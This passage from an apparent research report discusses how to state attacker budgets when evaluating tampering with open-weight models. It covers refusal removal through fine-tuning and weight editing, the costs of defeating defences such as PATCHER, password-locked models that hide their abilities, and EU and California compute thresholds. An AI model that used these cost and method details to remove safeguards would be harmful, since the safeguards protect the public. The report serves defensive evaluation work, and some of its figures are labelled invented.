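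These omissions matter because the experiment shows only what the model could do after the training that Wallace and colleagues ran, whatever budget they assumed for the adversary. On Tinker, a run of 32,000 rollouts with 40 turns each costs about $10,500 on gpt-oss-120b. For $1 million, an adversary could buy about 3 million such rollouts, or 11,500 attempts at each of the 264 challenges. Both runs fit the published description. If the real run was close in size to the smaller one, the study is weak evidence about an adversary who spends nearly 100 times as much. If it was close to the larger one, the small gain suggests that more compute on these challenges would achieve little.

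The budget covers GPU time, so it also doesn't specify whether the adversary may buy more tasks. At market prices of $200 to $2,000 each, $1 million would buy 500 to 5,000 new tasks. Those might help the adversary more than further training on the same 264, since Wallace and colleagues list small and incomplete training sets first among their limitations. Their security data, for example, contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

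They also concede that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and an adversary who trained the model on the missing documents might gain more than reinforcement learning provided. A budget stated in rollouts would not cover that training, because it uses text.

Some of the effort spent searching for training settings is hidden in earlier work, because the researchers had applied the method to o4-mini before the experiments on gpt-oss. According to the appendix of the model card, OpenAI also consulted its own researchers about the best settings. An outsider would have to find these by trial and error.

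### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, as did SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. The reviewers had a tight budget too, because OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

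One of METR's most urgent requests was for the study to clarify how much computing, expertise and data it assumed actors with few resources would have. METR counted this as done because the paper defines a threat model. But that definition begins with seven figures of GPU time and excellent infrastructure, so it describes a rich actor and hardly answers the request. The model card's main text says OpenAI clarified the costs of adversarial fine-tuning, but its appendix leaves cost estimates for follow-up.

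METR also notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Anyone who downloads those weights benefits from the start-up's budget without spending anything. People already publish models retrained to remove refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A budget should therefore state whether the adversary can start from someone else's modified copy.

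### Budgets for refusal removal

An adversary who only wants to weaken refusals needs far less than seven figures. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) used a version of gpt-oss-120b with weaker refusals as a tool for another experiment. Making it cost about $9, with $5 spent on generating data and $4 on supervised training. The same procedure cost about $25 on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The budget of Wallace and colleagues' adversary would cover the $9 procedure more than 100,000 times, so that budget is relevant mainly to capability gain.

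UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that testing a model's answers can't reveal the risks of modifying it, and that testers with full access to the weights can estimate the worst case more rigorously. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports an audit of this kind, in which outside researchers tested recent open-weight Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models. They removed refusals by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning, and compared each model with its predecessor.

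They state their budget more completely than Wallace and colleagues do. Each search ran 100 trials. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search on one H200 chip took 18 minutes with a simpler method and 81 minutes with a stronger one. At $3.39 an hour, these searches cost about $1 and $5, or somewhat more at H200 prices. The 31 timed searches took 18.1 hours in total. Because they report the trials, a reader can see the cost of the search as well as the cost of the edit that worked.

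Their results depended heavily on the choice of method and model. A simpler edit left refusals at their original level on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so testing that edit alone would have suggested the model was resistant, though it did not resist the stronger method. Testing only the Olmo models would have suggested that the newer release resists the simpler edit, and testing only the Mistral models the opposite. The researchers also warn that such an audit does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

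*Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defences for open-weight models, notes that evaluations of tampering also rarely state whether the model could reason before answering, although this measurably changes the results and the attacker can control it. Wallace and colleagues state the reasoning setting for both training and testing.

### Defences measured in supervised steps

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. If so, the main result of testing a defence is how much fine-tuning and data an adversary needs to undo the safeguards, and the units of that measurement matter as much as the number.

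*Deep Ignorance*, the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues, states its attack budget in unusual detail, giving steps, tokens and GPU-hours. Only the price of the text used in the attack remains uncertain.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents a defence called PATCHER, uses a much smaller attack. The default attacker trains for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful and 800 are ordinary mathematics problems. PATCHER repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, records how the attack moves the weights, and trains the model to stay safe when its weights move in that way.

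The attack made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary safety training answer 56% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 18% with PATCHER. When the harmful examples came from a different public collection, the figures were 76% without PATCHER and 71% with it, although the number of examples and steps was apparently the same. A budget of "1,000 examples and 2,000 steps" therefore describes both an attack that PATCHER mostly withstands and one that nearly defeats it. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

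The theory behind PATCHER explains why the number of steps matters, and also shows how narrow the guarantee is. The researchers bound the relative error $\sigma$ in the defence's estimate of how it should change the weights. In slightly different notation:

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(\lambda_-\,T_{\text{real}}+\lambda_+\,c\,(T_{\text{real}}-T_{\text{sim}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

$T_{\text{sim}}$ is the number of steps in the simulated attack, and $T_{\text{real}}$ is the number in the real attack, which must be at least $T_{\text{sim}}$. $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ limit how sharply the attacker's and the defender's losses can curve, and $c$ limits how steep the attacker's loss is relative to the defender's. The bound holds only for a small enough learning rate. Simulating longer attacks tightens it, but a longer real attack loosens it even if the simulated attack lengthens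 with it. In the experiments, extending the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped quickly, and further steps helped less.

The derivation assumes that the attacker uses the same examples and learning rate as the simulation and trains the model to reproduce written answers. A reinforcement-learning attacker has no written answers, so the bound does not apply to him.

### Whether supervised results carry over to reinforcement learning

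A defence that withstands a given number of supervised fine-tuning steps can still fail against reinforcement learning, especially if it protects the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a request is often still able to comply with it.

Feng and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by other researchers in which reinforcement learning easily bypassed defences against harmful fine-tuning. They also say that most earlier studies assumed the attacker would use supervised learning.

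Filtering is different because the filtered model lacks the knowledge, and a pass/fail grader supplies very little of it. A model that withstood O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens would therefore probably withstand reinforcement learning without tools. This is much less certain with tools, because the study's defences failed once the attacker also supplied a passage containing the answer. An agent that searches the web can find such passages itself, and Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to do this kind of searching. The 10,000 supervised steps do not test resistance to an adversary who trains the model to search.

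The gpt-oss study is a partial check, since OpenAI had also filtered that model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests, so this filtering seems to have had little effect. Casper and colleagues note that such studies are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered. O'Brien and colleagues' filter was also probably much stricter than OpenAI's, since it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

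When the same model is trained with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, neither method is consistently better. Reinforcement learning did better in Feng and colleagues' refusal experiments. In the security tests on gpt-oss, neither method improved the model much. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, good demonstrations did better than rewards when the locked model performed very badly. No fixed conversion rate between supervised steps and reinforcement-learning steps fits all these cases. The starting success rate probably explains much of the difference, so defenders could make their results more useful by reporting how often the protected model complies before any attack.

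Some recent studies drop the supervised attacker or give the attacker more freedom. *Bait* (2026) proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning of AI agents that works by probing the reward function. A supervised attack has no reward function, so supervised steps could not measure the strength of this defence. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences erode under continued training, lets the attacker choose the data, the training objective and the number of updates. It also requires the attacked model to remain generally capable, since a model that complies with requests but writes gibberish is useless to the attacker.

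*A Few Steps Further* defines harm by how well the model predicts particular written answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning could comply in its own words and still predict those answers badly. A test for both kinds of attacker should therefore also grade the answers the model writes itself.

### Units stated and missing

The table lists what each study reports about its attack.

| Study | Aim | Units stated | Units missing |
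|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Find the worst-case biology and security skills of gpt-oss-120b | Assumed GPU budget of seven figures; 264 security challenges | Rollouts, steps, actual spending, cost of data and environments, number of runs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Test whether filtered models can relearn dangerous biology | 10,000 steps; 305 million tokens; 34 GPU-hours | A firm price for the text; any reinforcement-learning attack |
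| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* | Protect refusals against supervised attacks | 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful; 2,000 steps | In the main experiments, the attacker's GPU-hours and any reinforcement-learning attack |
| Feng and colleagues | Compare both kinds of attack on refusals and defend against reinforcement learning | 100 reinforcement-learning or 500 supervised steps; hours on one H200 | Rollouts, in the cost comparison |
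| Greenblatt and colleagues | Recover abilities hidden behind a password | Number of demonstrations; answers generated per round; rounds | The smallest number of answers that would work |
| *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* | Test whether newer models resist refusal removal better | 100 trials per search; minutes on one H200 | Any budget for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which the audit does not cover |

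## Ways of stating the whole budget, compared on one example

An adversary pays for more than the final training run. The whole modification budget is

$$B = F_{\text{env}} + F_{\text{grader}} + C_{\text{search}} + C$$

- $F_{\text{env}}$ is the fixed cost of the environments, including the prompts.
- $F_{\text{grader}}$ is the fixed cost of the grader, such as writing an answer key.
- $C_{\text{search}}$ is the search cost.
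- $C$ is the cost of the final run, from the earlier formula for reading, writing, updating and grading.

The table applies this to the example run of 200 prompts and 32,000 rollouts. Every figure except the last run's $264 is an illustrative assumption, including the specialist rate, which is again $100 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | An hour to write and check each of the 200 prompts | $20,000 |
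| Grader | Ten minutes to write each reference answer; a program compares the text | $3,300 |
| Search | Ten short trial runs, one failed full run and a week of a specialist's time | $4,900 |
| Final run | 78 GPU-hours at $3.39 | $264 |
| Total | | $28,500 |

The final run accounts for less than 1% of the total.

### Search cost

An adversary seldom gets a run right the first time. Suppose he makes $n$ trial runs, each a share $v$ of the full length, and a share $h$ of his full-length runs fail. If $W$ is the cost of wages during the search, he should expect to spend

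$$C_{\text{search}} = n\,v\,C + \frac{h}{1-h}\,C + W$$

Ten trials at a quarter of the full length cost $660. If half of the full runs fail, the failed runs add an average of $264 for each successful one, and wages add $4,000. The trials and failed runs together use 3.5 times as much computing as the final run, and the wages cost more than all the computing.

Real searches can be far larger. Wang and colleagues' search for a good training problem used about 16 times as many rollouts as the example run.

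Developers usually leave such work out when they count compute. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, argues that developers should not count discarded versions of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That is sensible for describing a finished model, but an adversary still spends compute on the runs he discards, and choosing among runs can greatly affect the result. In Mao and colleagues' eight runs on random rewards, the best run gained more than twice as much as the average.

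An evaluator who ignores the search can err in either direction. If he tunes a method over a hundred runs and reports only the cost of the last one, he understates the cost of the attack. If he makes just one untuned run, he underestimates what an adversary could do by spending the same money on several shorter runs and continuing the best.

### Five statements of the same budget

The table states the example budget in five ways. The last column assumes that GPU prices halve while everything else costs the same.

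| Way of stating it | The example | If GPU prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| One sum of money | $28,500 | The same sum buys twice as many rollouts |
| Compute | 351 GPU-hours, of which 78 are for the final run | The limit stays the same but costs half as much |
| Separate limits | 200 prompts, 144,000 rollouts, 12 runs, $23,300 for prompts and answer key | The limits stay the same, and a real adversary could exceed them more easily |
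| Fixed procedure | The published prompts, key and program, run once on each model | The procedure stays the same but costs half as much |
| Curve | Scores after 8,000, 32,000 and 640,000 rollouts | The same scores appear at lower prices |

### One sum of money

Stating the budget in money puts demonstrations, prompts, grading and GPU time on one scale. Money is also the constraint most buyers face, and it lets an evaluator compare a lone hobbyist with a well-funded group.

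Wallace and colleagues stated their adversary's GPU budget this way, and California legislators tried something similar in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would from 2027 have covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so two companies with different discounts would have calculated the same cost for the same run.

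A single total lets the adversary choose how to divide the money. If he finds a free set of questions with an answer key, has working training software and doesn't count his own time, he can spend the whole $28,500 on computing. That buys about 3.45 million rollouts, 108 times as many as the final run. He is within the limit, but an evaluator who tested 32,000 rollouts has learned little about what he can do. An adversary with free access to an employer's GPUs could do even more without spending anything.

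The amount a fixed sum of money buys also changes in ways that are hard to predict. Computing may not be the item whose price falls fastest. Generated tasks at the price reported for *EnactToM* would cut the $20,000 for environments by about 90%. GPU prices can also rise, and the increase in one-year H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis reported cut what a fixed sum could rent by 28% in five months.

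### Compute, alone or as a share of the original training

A compute budget is much harder to rearrange, because an adversary can't turn spare GPU-hours into expert answers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the main arguments for measuring models by training compute. Training compute tends to rise with general capability and cost, a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it, for instance against a cloud provider's records. The study recommends compute thresholds for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but not for tracking particular capabilities over time.

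**The European one-third rule.** Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it and meet other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

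If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk, its category for the most advanced models, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

The Commission prefers a share to an absolute number because training on the same data takes more operations on a larger model, and a share adjusts for model size.

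Suppose the developer of the example model trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the Commission gives for two smaller, unnamed language models. At six operations per parameter per token, that is $3.0\times10^{24}$ operations, and the threshold, a third of that, is $1.0\times10^{24}$. The example run uses $1.6\times10^{19}$ operations, or 0.0005% of the original training. The adversary could repeat the run about 62,000 times, for $16.5 million, before reaching the threshold.

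That is more than the original training would have cost. It would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $5.7 million, if the chips ran at 50% of capacity, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples. Reinforcement learning leaves much of the chip idle, so the adversary pays more for each operation. He could spend nearly three times what the original training would have cost and still use less than a third as many operations.

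**Whether sampling counts.** The Commission does not mention reinforcement-learning rollouts when it explains what to count, and whether they count seems to depend on the model. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which, read narrowly, includes the updates but not the sampling. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase but interpret it more broadly, to include any computation that creates training inputs depending on the model's current state, such as self-play. Rollouts fit that description.

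For a model with systemic risk, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. Sampling rollouts probably counts too, although rollouts are not quite synthetic data in the usual sense. The Commission does not count training reward models, or failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them.

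Whether sampling is counted makes little difference for the example run, because sampling takes 25% of the operations and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. It matters far more for other methods. Erben and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 540 times as many operations to generate each move as to train on it.

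The operation count can also depend on whether the server caches the conversation, even though the trained model is the same either way. In the 40-turn rollouts described earlier, sampling takes a third as many operations as updating if the server caches the conversation, and seven times as many if it doesn't. The Commission excludes recomputation that saves memory. Rereading a conversation because the server didn't store the results looks similar, but the Commission doesn't address this case.

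**California's running total.** California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 according to the National Law Review, sets an absolute threshold. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a "frontier model" is a general model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including both the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The explicit mention of reinforcement learning suggests that sampling counts too, though the summary doesn't discuss it.

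The two rules treat repeated modification differently. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute behind the version it received. If each compares its own work only with that version, none crosses the European threshold, even though total compute has grown by a factor of 3.7. A running total includes all five modifications. But most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so those duties would not apply to a small company or a lone adversary.

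**What a compute limit misses.** Legislators designed these thresholds to determine which companies have legal duties, not to measure what an adversary can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold. A company that crosses it has to document its changes and new training data, with further duties if the model has systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including by restricting market access and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An adversary who trains a model in private and never offers it to anyone has little reason to care about these rules.

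Large changes can also take little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original training compute. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, which greatly improved its reasoning. If another company had post-trained the pretrained model in the same way, it would have used about 25% as much compute as the original developer, which is below the one-third threshold.

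Falling prices do not change a compute limit, but better training methods let the adversary achieve more within it. If the limit is a percentage of the original model's training compute, it also grows as developers train larger models, so the same percentage may allow an adversary to do much more to next year's model. The Commission expects more modifiers to cross its threshold as they use more compute, and may change its approach.

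### A list of separate limits

An evaluator can limit each resource on its own. For the example, the list might read:

- 200 prompts and no demonstrations
- 144,000 rollouts across all runs, including the search
- 4,000 tokens per rollout and no tools
- $20,000 for environments and $3,300 for the grader
- 12 runs, counting short trials
- one week of a specialist's time

METR moved towards a list like this when it asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about poorly resourced actors, and O'Brien and colleagues came close to one in their biology study. The list is useful when there is no known rate for converting one resource into another, as in runs that combine a few demonstrations with many rollouts. It also shows which resource limits the adversary. If the adversary runs out of prompts long before rollouts, an evaluator can test what happens with more prompts.

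An adversary can still use whatever the list leaves out. This list omits partial credit, starting from a copy that somebody else has already modified, and sampling many answers after training and keeping the best.

Separate limits can also be too strict. The adversary who gets his prompts for free has $23,300 left, which he cannot spend on computing under the list. An evaluator who respects the list allows him 144,000 rollouts, but with a single total budget he could afford 24 times as many. It would help to relax the limits, for example by letting him move money between items as long as he does not exceed the total.

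The counts in a list don't change when prices do, so last year's test is easy to repeat. But each time GPU prices fall, an adversary with less money can afford 144,000 rollouts, so the evaluator has to revise the list to represent an adversary with the same amount of money as before.

### A fixed, published training procedure

Evaluators can also agree on a training program, a set of prompts, a grader and all the settings, then run them on every model. In the example, anyone could download the 200 prompts and the answer key, train for 10 passes and report the score. Differences between models' scores would then come from the models and from chance, not from the attacker's skill. Repeating the run with several random seeds shows how much is due to chance.

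Casper and colleagues argue for a shared framework. They write that researchers measure tampering in tokens, steps, compute or effort, with no standard procedure for testing frontier models. This makes results hard to compare, and developers can pass weak tests with superficial safeguards. They point to two toolkits from 2025 that run a set of attacks on a model, but say neither covers the full range.

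Publishing the exact attack procedure also lets a developer train the model to withstand that attack and little else. According to Casper and colleagues, studies of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside researchers usually break these defences within several hundred steps. They were writing about safeguards added after pretraining, not about filtering the training data.

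With the same 78 GPU-hours, the adversary can depart from the published settings by changing the learning rate, choosing better prompts or starting with easier tasks. A fixed recipe may also suit one model better than another. A standard test built on the recipe Khatri and colleagues used before they changed the precision of the arithmetic would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve.

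A reasonable compromise is to publish a small set of procedures and let an independent team search for better ones within a stated budget. Results from the published procedures would show how models compare, and the team's best result would show how much those procedures underestimate what an adversary could do.

A fixed procedure becomes a weaker attack as methods improve. Evaluators can add a new version and run both on the same models for a while, so old results remain useful. They also need models whose weights are public, since nobody can repeat a procedure on a service that has shut down. For dangerous capabilities, the prompts and grader could help real attackers, so evaluators would have to share them privately or publish only a harmless counterpart.

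### A curve of capability against spending

A curve gives the score at many budgets, while each of the other statements gives it at only one. So a reader who thinks the evaluator chose the wrong budget can look up the score at another. The curve is also the closest match to $C(M,b)$, the capability a model reaches within a budget $b$.

In this example, an evaluator could make one run of 640,000 rollouts and save copies of the model after 8,000 and 32,000 rollouts. The scores below are invented. The total includes $28,200 for environments, the grader and a search that is not repeated for the longer run.

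| Rollouts | Compute for the run | Total budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 20% |
| 8,000 | $66 | $28,300 | 30% |
| 32,000 | $264 | $28,500 | 40% |
| 640,000 | $5,280 | $33,500 | 50% |

Going from 8,000 rollouts to 640,000 multiplies the compute by 80 but raises the total cost by only 18%, from $28,300 to $33,500. Almost anyone who could afford the prompts, the answer key and the shortest run could also afford the longest. Stopping the evaluation early is therefore a poor way to imitate an adversary with little money, and the curve should extend well past the point where compute becomes a noticeable part of the total cost.

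Khatri et al. and Tan et al. have drawn such curves for compute. Mao et al. define reachability as the best expected performance within a training budget, which also fits this approach. None of them included environments, graders or wages in the budget.

The curve sets no upper limit that an adversary could evade, but a reader can still trust it too much. A copy saved halfway through a long run may be worse than a model trained with settings chosen for a short run, so the left side of the curve may be too low. If the curve ends too soon, it can miss a late jump like the one Sun and colleagues saw after about 420,000 rollouts. A curve for compute also assumes that the prompts stay the same. If the adversary buys 2,000 new prompts, the model may follow a higher curve that nobody has measured.

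Curves stay useful longer if the evaluator plots scores against rollouts or GPU-hours and lists the fixed costs separately. When prices change, a reader can then recalculate the dollar figures without training anything. As recipes improve, the scores will still understate what the same budget can achieve.

### Converting between supervised and reinforcement-learning budgets

With two curves, an evaluator can work out how much supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a given amount of reinforcement learning. He chooses a test and a target score $s$, trains the same model by both methods at several sizes, and finds the smallest budget at which each method reaches $s$. The conversion rate is

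$$\rho(s)=\frac{b_{\text{RL}}(s)}{b_{\text{SFT}}(s)}$$

where $b_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning budget and $b_{\text{SFT}}$ the supervised one. He has to tune both methods with equal care and average several runs, or the rate will mostly reflect which method he knows better.

The next table continues the invented example. Demonstrations cost $100 each, and the compute for supervised training is small enough to ignore.

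| Target score | Demonstrations | Rollouts | Rollouts per demonstration | Cost of demonstrations | Compute for rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 8,000 | 800 | $1,000 | $66 |
| 40% | 20 | 32,000 | 1,600 | $2,000 | $264 |
| 50% | 100 | 640,000 | 6,400 | $10,000 | $5,280 |
| 60% | 400 | Not reached | None | $40,000 | None |

The rate rises eightfold between scores of 30% and 50%, and no rate exists at 60%, so an evaluator has to report the score along with the rate. Which method is cheaper also depends on the fixed costs. If the prompts and answer key are free, reinforcement learning is cheaper up to a score of 50%. If they cost $23,300, the demonstrations are cheaper at every score in the table.

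The rate does not carry over to another model or task because the two budgets depend on different things. If the starting success rate falls from 20% to 0.1%, the model needs 200 times as many rollouts to produce each success at the start of training, while a good demonstration may work almost as well as before. Worse demonstrations change only the supervised budget.

In Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, the rate on code was at most about 32,000 rollouts per good demonstration. On mathematics, the same reinforcement-learning method failed, so there was no rate to calculate.

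A developer therefore cannot use a published rate to convert the 10,000 supervised steps a defence withstood into the number of rollouts it would withstand. Finding that number requires running the reinforcement-learning attack.

### A filled-in reporting form

The form below gives the separate limits, the total in dollars, the share of the original compute and a short curve. A study of dangerous capabilities could publish every entry without revealing its prompts, reward design or training settings. An asterisk marks an assumption or an invented result.

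| Entry | Example run |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Qwen3-14B; the adversary holds the weights |
| Aim | Capability gain |
| Date and prices | September 2026; $3.39 per H100-hour; $100 per hour for specialists* |
| Resources counted as free | Model weights and training software* |
| Starting success rate | 20%* |
| Demonstrations | None |
| Prompts, passes and group size | $P = 200$, $E = 10$, $G = 16$ |
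| Rollouts in the final run | $N = 32{,}000$ |
| Rollout length and tools | $L = 4{,}000$ tokens; no tools |
| Tokens in the final run | 16 million read, 128 million written, 144 million in updates |
| Grader | Pass/fail text match; rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones* |
| Fixed cost of environments | $20,000* |
| Fixed cost of grader | $3,300* |
| Search | 10 trials at a quarter of full length, 1 failed full run and 1 week of a specialist's time; 112,000 rollouts, 273 GPU-hours, $4,900* |
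| Final run | 78 GPU-hours; $1.2\times10^{19}$ operations for updating and $0.4\times10^{19}$ for sampling; $264 |
| Total budget | $28,500* |
| Share of original training compute | 0.0005% for the final run, 0.002% with the search* |
| Test conditions | One attempt per question; no tools |
| Score before and after | 20% and 40%* |
| Curve | 30% after 8,000 rollouts, 40% after 32,000 and 50% after 640,000* |
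| Not tested | More prompts, partial credit, demonstrations, tools, repeated attempts at test time |
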